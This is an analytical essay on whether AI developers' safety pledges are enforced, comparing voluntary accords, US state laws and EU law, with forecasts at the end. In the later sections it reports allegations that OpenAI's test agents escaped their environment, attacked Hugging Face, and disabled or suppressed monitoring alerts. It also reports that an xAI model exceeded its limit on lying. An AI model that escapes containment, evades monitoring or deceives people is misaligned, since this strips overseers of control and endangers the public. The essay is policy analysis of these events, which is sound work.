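Investors may also come to enforce these pledges. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public on 26 October, and warned in the filing that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important. But they can claim only for money they lost, so they would have no reason to sue over a broken safety promise that raised the share price.

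### What the statutes add

A statute can require a company to keep a promise it would rather drop. The table compares the accord and the FTC's powers with three AI laws. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the RAISE Act is New York's law on the same subject.

| Arrangement | Duty | Start | Who checks | Who pays | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
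| White House accord | Set up four layers of control | Signed September 2026 | An auditor the company chooses | The company | None stated | First deadline 31 December 2026 |
| FTC Act | Don't deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | In force for decades | FTC, through demands for documents and testimony | Mostly taxpayers | Usually none at first; over $50,000 per violation of an order | Investigation open, no formal action by 4 November 2026 |
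| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | January 2026 | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | Taxpayers | $1m per violation | Public allegation against OpenAI, which denies it |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fees on large developers | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Not yet in force |
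| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself | EU budget | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits in addition to the published plans and incident reports common in state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require such audits. If the audits work, they would address the main weakness of SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework but does not provide for anyone to check whether it does.

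The penalties under SB 53 and EU law differ far more than the duties. A developer with $10 billion in yearly sales could be fined at most $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of those sales, for one violation of SB 53, whereas the EU could fine it $300 million. By the deterrence condition, a $1 million fine can't by itself make a company delay a valuable release, even if the state catches every breach. The fine may still matter because a lawsuit would bring publicity, or because managers don't want to break the law.

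Large developers in New York pay fees to cover the cost of the office overseeing them, an arrangement that resembles assessed contributions. The office therefore doesn't have to compete with schools or roads for funding. A developer can't reduce its fee to punish the office for an unwelcome finding, though the state's politicians could still keep the office small.

The EU combines a voluntary code of practice with a binding law. The AI Act sets general duties for developers, and the code, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

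The federal government opposes the state laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state laws. The order required the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge such laws in court. It did not cancel any of them, since only Congress or a court can override a valid state law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has much in common with the accord, including outside evaluation. A federal statute could give the accord's commitments legal force, or replace stricter state laws with weaker federal rules.

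### A complaint under California's law

The earlier dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex became a test of SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Before SB 53, OpenAI's interpretation of its framework would have been final in practice. Now a court could decide what the framework required, but only if California's attorney general brings a case. The Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty, and the law doesn't oblige the attorney general to act on a complaint.

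OpenAI's defence would be stronger against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of not following its framework, because SB 53 makes an exception only for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. However, a court would have to settle what an ambiguous passage in the framework means before deciding whether OpenAI had failed to follow it.

Developers can also limit what the state can enforce under SB 53 by promising less in the framework the law requires. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more detailed promises in a separate document, as Anthropic has done.

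SB 53 doesn't apply to earlier releases, so the state can't penalise xAI for exceeding its own limit on lying with Grok Code Fast 1, which it released four months before the law took effect. The same conduct today could cost xAI up to $1 million, unless a court accepted the company's argument that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

### Public bodies and their resources

Government institutes could check developers' claims without depending on developers for fees, but most are small and can test a model only if its developer agrees. The table gives their resources in the year shown.

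| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m a year (2025) | By agreement | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | By agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Can demand access | The European Commission can fine developers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m to set it up (announced 2025) | By agreement | None |
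| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts (2026) | None | None |

By these figures, the British institute has more money than its American and Australian counterparts, but it can't stop a release. The EU's office has the legal powers, but many of its staff work on research funding, business support and other tasks. Budgets and staff numbers are therefore a poor guide to which body could enforce a pledge.

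The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and publish yearly assessments of the evidence on AI. The panel does not prescribe what governments should do and is not meant to enforce anything. More money would improve its reports but would not give it the power to inspect a developer's files.

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether the framework would be published, according to Semafor's *White House Silent on Public Release of Its AI Framework*. If the rules of a review are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that took part had to do anything difficult.

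### Speed and flexibility

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that legislation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The accord offers some support for this view, since the companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later.

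California's SB 53 took longer than an accord, but it weakens the argument that legislation is too slow to matter. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The state had a head start, though, because lawmakers had already debated a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

The better argument for the voluntary approach is flexibility. The libertarian Cato Institute says detailed rules written in advance can harm innovation, and praises the accord for letting companies choose auditors without government licences. Nobody yet knows which safety tests work best. If lawmakers require a test that proves useless, companies may have to keep passing it for years, which is how Wijen's means-ends gap arises. Cato also thinks the FTC's ability to punish broken promises gives the voluntary approach enough force.

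But it acknowledges that the accord would impose no duty on a new developer that never signed it, and that small companies had no say in standards that courts might later treat as normal practice. The document doesn't define what the government may do to a company that fails. The Cato Institute fears that officials could use this uncertainty to punish companies arbitrarily, and cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a possible tool. Vague enforcement could therefore be too weak or too harsh, depending on whether a company has friends in government.

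David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing security laws would already punish negligent companies. Safety campaigners answer that those laws apply only after something has gone wrong. The prospect of liability gives a company reason to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, but it works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than everything the company owns. Someone has to check the safeguards against such disasters beforehand.

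Audits might also help companies more than the public. The Cato Institute suggests that courts could use audits to distinguish a reckless company from one that had an unforeseeable accident. That would be reasonable if the audits were thorough, but otherwise judges could treat having an auditor as proof of care, as they did with equal opportunity offices.

A law can require independent audits and public results while leaving the tests to experts who revise them regularly. The EU's code of practice already works roughly this way. Such a law keeps most of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary arrangements want, but companies cannot withdraw from it.

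### Proposals for a stronger overseer

Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the accord's outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The agency would then learn about a failed audit even if the board preferred to keep it quiet, and it would learn from other companies' results what a good audit looks like. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

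The signatories' regular meetings could also grow into an industry standards body. American stockbrokers have a strong one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees, and it can inspect them, fine them or ban them from the business. A federal agency approves its rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests quickly, and a developer could not escape its oversight by resigning.

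Without such a law, a standards body would face the same antitrust risk as the Frontier Model Forum. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and warns that the meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Government supervision would reduce this risk and make the body harder to ignore.

A national body can't bind developers in other countries. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems and require audits. The nuclear agency has inspectors and receives mandatory contributions from its member states. But when it finds a serious breach, it refers the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members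 can veto punishment.

An AI agency on that model would struggle most with the United States and China, which have many of the leading developers and each hold a veto on the Security Council. The agency could still be useful if it could inspect and publish its findings without the Council's approval, because governments might then learn that a rival was keeping its promises. Neither country is likely to accept that arrangement unless it expects to learn more about the other than it reveals about itself.

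## Whether the pattern predicts that AI safety pledges go unenforced

The claim that AI developers' safety pledges will go unenforced can mean that a developer won't keep its pledge, that it will rewrite the pledge before having to act on it, or that it will break the pledge without penalty. Decoupling theory predicts something different for each. Developers have already rewritten their promises to pause, which is consistent with the second forecast. The third has become less certain since California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

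### Three forecasts

| Forecast | Where the theory expects it most | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer won't keep the pledge | Pledges that are costly, hard to observe and checked by nobody independent | Conduct against the text in force |
| The developer will rewrite it first | Costly pledges whose breach people would notice | Dated versions of the text |
| A breach will bring no penalty | Enforcers who depend on the developer or need its consent | Fines, court orders and settlements |

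The first forecast, which comes directly from Meyer and Rowan, is that most companies that promise to publish a document will do so, because publishing costs little and anyone can see the result. The gap between promise and action should be much wider for pledges to reserve computing power for a research team, which is expensive and happens out of public view.

Meyer and Rowan's theory gives less reason to expect companies to rewrite their pledges. If nobody checks whether a company keeps its pledge, the company can leave the wording alone and keep the approval it brings. Rewriting makes sense when a breach would be embarrassing, for example if a company published test results that required a pause under its pledge and then released the model anyway. Closer scrutiny should therefore lead to fewer broken pledges and more rewritten ones, so counting only breaches would overstate how well scrutiny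 worked.

The forecasts also give very different numbers. Suppose developers make 100 pledges, rewrite 30 before they become binding, break 28 of the other 70, and are penalised for three of those breaches. One could truthfully report that developers broke 28 per cent of their pledges, that they failed to deliver what 58 per cent originally promised, or that 89 per cent of breaches went unpunished.

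### Forecasting from past cases

Suppose a researcher collects 100 old pledges, of which 50 were kept and 50 failed. Outside inspection was missing for 40 of the failed pledges and 20 of the kept ones. Of the 60 pledges without inspection, 40 failed, so a similar new pledge has a 67 per cent chance of failing. With inspection, the chance is 10 in 40, or 25 per cent.

Now suppose the researcher found these cases in newspapers, which reported every failure but only one in four kept pledges. In that case, 200 pledges were actually kept, 80 of them without inspection.

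| | Unkept | Kept, in the sample | Failure rate in the sample | Kept, in reality | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside inspection | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80 | 33% |
| Outside inspection | 10 | 30 | 25% | 120 | 8% |
| All pledges | 50 | 50 | 50% | 200 | 20% |

If *f* is the share of all pledges that fail, the chance of failure without inspection is

0.8*f* ÷ (0.8*f* + 0.4(1 − *f*))

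because inspection was missing for 80 per cent of the failures and 40 per cent of the successes. The answer is 67 per cent when *f* is 0.5 and 33 per cent when it is 0.2.

The sample distorts the comparison between the two kinds of pledge less than it distorts the failure rates. The odds of failure are six times as high without inspection both in the sample (2 to 1 compared with 1 to 3) and in reality (1 to 2 compared with 1 to 12). The two ratios may differ if inspection affects which failures become known. If another 40 uninspected pledges failed and nobody found out, the true failure rate without inspection is 80 in 160, or 50 per cent.

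The 25 per cent figure also doesn't show what would happen if someone imposed inspection on a reluctant party, because the parties that accept inspectors may be the ones that meant to comply anyway. Outside audits of Responsible Care had no clear average effect on pollution.

Scholars tend to write about oversight bodies that have gone wrong, such as the Federal Election Commission, so the older cases are a better guide to which pledges fail than to how many. It is safer to estimate how many fail from a complete list, which doesn't depend on which companies made the news. Of the 20 companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul, 12 had published one by the end of 2025.

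### Earlier predictions and what happened

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped refine the idea of a responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its safety framework. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he thought even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if the company couldn't get its safeguards ready in time, but he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. In a later discussion, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant wondered whether companies would follow through, and called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions".

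Anthropic hoped its policy would spread. It wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it wanted to show such policies were viable "as possible standards", and in the October 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that risk governance should be "exportable".

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, saw two ways the frameworks might become stronger. Public grades could start a "race to the top" among companies that wanted to look responsible, and governments could incorporate the frameworks into regulation. Their rubric covers how hard a company's commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply and whether third parties scrutinise the framework. These criteria are close to the conditions emphasised in decoupling theory.

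Others expected less of the companies' safety policies. *You can still have the RSP commitment rule be a foundation*, a comment on the Seoul commitments, raises the concern that the policies would stay weak while making policymakers too optimistic. Gallagher quotes Hermle and Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard inconvenient policies. Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public or political pressure could enforce the policies against a company's business interests.

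| Prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policies can't replace regulation (2023) | Eight of 20 Seoul signatories published no framework by the end of 2025 | Right |
| They make a pause more likely (2023) | Companies paused after incidents; OpenAI's framework may have contributed | Unclear |
| Grades could start a race to the top (2024) | More companies have frameworks, but four leading ones weakened their promises to pause | Mostly wrong so far |
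| Governments could fold frameworks into regulation (2024) | California requires large developers to publish and follow one | Right |
| Companies will discard the policies once inconvenient (July 2024) | They dropped or weakened promises to pause but kept the documents | Right about the costliest clause |
| Outside pressure won't enforce them (July 2024) | California has sued OpenAI, without a ruling yet | Open |

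Hermle and Leicht's prediction held up well because they named the cause as well as the outcome. Anthropic's chief scientist later gave competition as a reason for the change, much as they had expected. It was reasonable to doubt them in 2024, because a company that drops a promise looks untrustworthy and has to dismantle the staff and routines it built around that promise. Those deterrents may explain why the companies still have frameworks at all.

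None of these predictions included a date or a probability, so the verdicts are rough. Predictions that something "could" happen are also easier to satisfy than predictions that it "will". Gallagher quoted Hermle and Leicht in 2026 because events had matched their predictions. This is the newspaper problem again, since pessimists whose forecasts failed are quoted less often.

The prediction about regulation also needs qualifying. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law, SB 53, has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 by dropping provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry. Hermle and Leicht had warned that a law based on the companies' own policies would limit lawmakers to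 ideas the companies found tolerable. They had a point, although a stronger law might not have been enacted, since California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

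The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

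The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are much older and broader than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 for eighty violations, a trivial sum for OpenAI, and $2.5 billion for a million.

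The case weakens the simplest version of the third forecast, that nobody will ever try to punish a developer. The forecast may still hold in a narrower form, in which a developer has little to fear if it breaks a pledge without visibly hurting anyone. Bonta acted after an attack with an identifiable victim, but complaints about missing safeguards or documents, including the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, have produced no public enforcement case. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project also said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to.

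### Whether regulation breeds ceremony

If voluntary pledges are weak, adding more laws may not help. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that as rules multiply, an organisation may look better governed while losing control of its AI systems.

Take a bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a supplier. New rules lead it to set up an ethics committee, a compliance review and a legal review. Frimpong describes four things that may then go wrong:

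- Authority fragments, because each group owns part of the decision and nobody owns all of it.
- Some of the new structures are symbolic, such as a committee that can advise but not veto.
- Control moves outside, since the supplier can change a model that the bank must answer for.
- Intervention slows down while a faulty model waits for several approvals.

Frimpong thinks the committee can make things worse by taking authority from the people who could have acted. This claim goes further than decoupling, in which the committee is merely disconnected from the work.

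Nobody has tested the hypothesis. Frimpong calls his propositions exploratory and says they need systematic testing across sectors. He lists signs such as unclear veto power and delayed decisions, but finding them wouldn't show that regulation caused them. Organisations with the most complicated AI probably attract the most rules and also have the most trouble controlling their systems. A better test would record who can stop a release, and how quickly, before and after a law takes effect, and compare developers the law covers with those it doesn't.

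The hypothesis fits banks and hospitals better than AI developers, which build their own models rather than depend on a supplier. Anthropic's thinner framework for SB 53 is consistent with the claim about symbolic structures. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to pause work in 2026, when California's law was already in force, which is some evidence against paralysis.

### How AI differs from the older cases

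AI developers are far fewer than the chemical companies or the states that ratified human rights treaties. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so reporters and regulators can follow each of them and notice if one falls behind. But each company also matters more to the governments that might punish it. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Similar dependence made UN officials cautious about their donors, but California sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence evidently doesn't always stop a government from acting.

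Many people at these companies believe the danger is real. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A chemical company in 1990 probably had fewer employees who thought its products might end in catastrophe. Staff like these can turn a written commitment into practice, as the budget specialists in Tilcsik's study did, but only if they stay and gain some power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, believed the danger was real but did not get the chips it argued for.

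AI incidents can be very visible. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in catching misaligned behaviour. Public campaigns may add to the pressure. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In the treaty studies, promises seemed to do the most good where people could use them against their own government. But AI incidents also bring new pledges, which need checking like the old ones.

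The visible incidents are a small part of the total. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the company says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The older cases lack this difficulty, since an object under inspection, such as a ferry, can't interfere with the inspector. OpenAI also found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so the first forecast may grow more likely with time even if the companies' intentions stay the same.

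Competition also makes AI safety pledges harder to keep. A developer that pauses may lose customers to rivals within weeks, a risk that a government doesn't face when it stops torturing prisoners. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. If she is right, a law that binds all the main developers should make costly pledges easier to keep, at least until foreign competitors catch up.

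Because AI changes quickly, companies rewrite their safety frameworks more often, and the rewrites are harder to interpret. A safety test from 2024 may be useless for a model from 2026, so a company that never revised its framework would be negligent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the same problem for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Revision alone is therefore weak evidence of retreat. A better test is whether the new text still requires the company to do something expensive, and Anthropic's no longer does so on pausing.

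Together, these differences make it more likely than in the older cases that developers will rewrite costly promises, and less likely that a serious public incident will draw no legal response. The older pattern still seems roughly to fit costly work that outsiders can't see, such as giving safety researchers enough computing power.

### Predictions to check

The predictions below start from early December 2026, and their probabilities are rough judgements because the older cases were selected too narrowly to give a base rate. By 31 December, the accord's signatories are also due to announce a process for implementing their internal controls, according to CNA. Announcements and appointments are visible and easy to make, so the theory predicts that the companies will make most of them.

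| Date to check | Prediction | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | At least five of the six accord signatories have said publicly that they have hired an external auditor | 75% |
| 30 June 2027 | At least one of the six has published its auditor's full report | 10% |
| 5 July 2027 | OpenAI has published enough figures for an outsider to check its four-year promise of 20 per cent of its computing power | 5% |
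| 31 December 2027 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has again weakened a written condition for stopping development | 70% |
| 31 December 2027 | One of those four has paused training of a model for at least three months and said that its written framework required it | 10% |
| 31 December 2027 | OpenAI has paid, or agreed to pay, money to end California's November 2026 suit | 25% |
| 31 December 2027 | A developer has paid a penalty under SB 53 | 10% |

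To score the list, an observer can count each prediction as 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the stated chance, square the difference and average the results across the list. A lower score is better, and someone who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

The second, third and fifth predictions are the hardest test of the theory, because each involves a burdensome step that no outsider can currently force a company to take. If two of them come true, decoupling is a poor predictor of how these companies behave. If fewer than three signatories have announced an auditor by the end of January, the theory has failed in the opposite direction, because it predicted that companies would keep an easy, visible promise.
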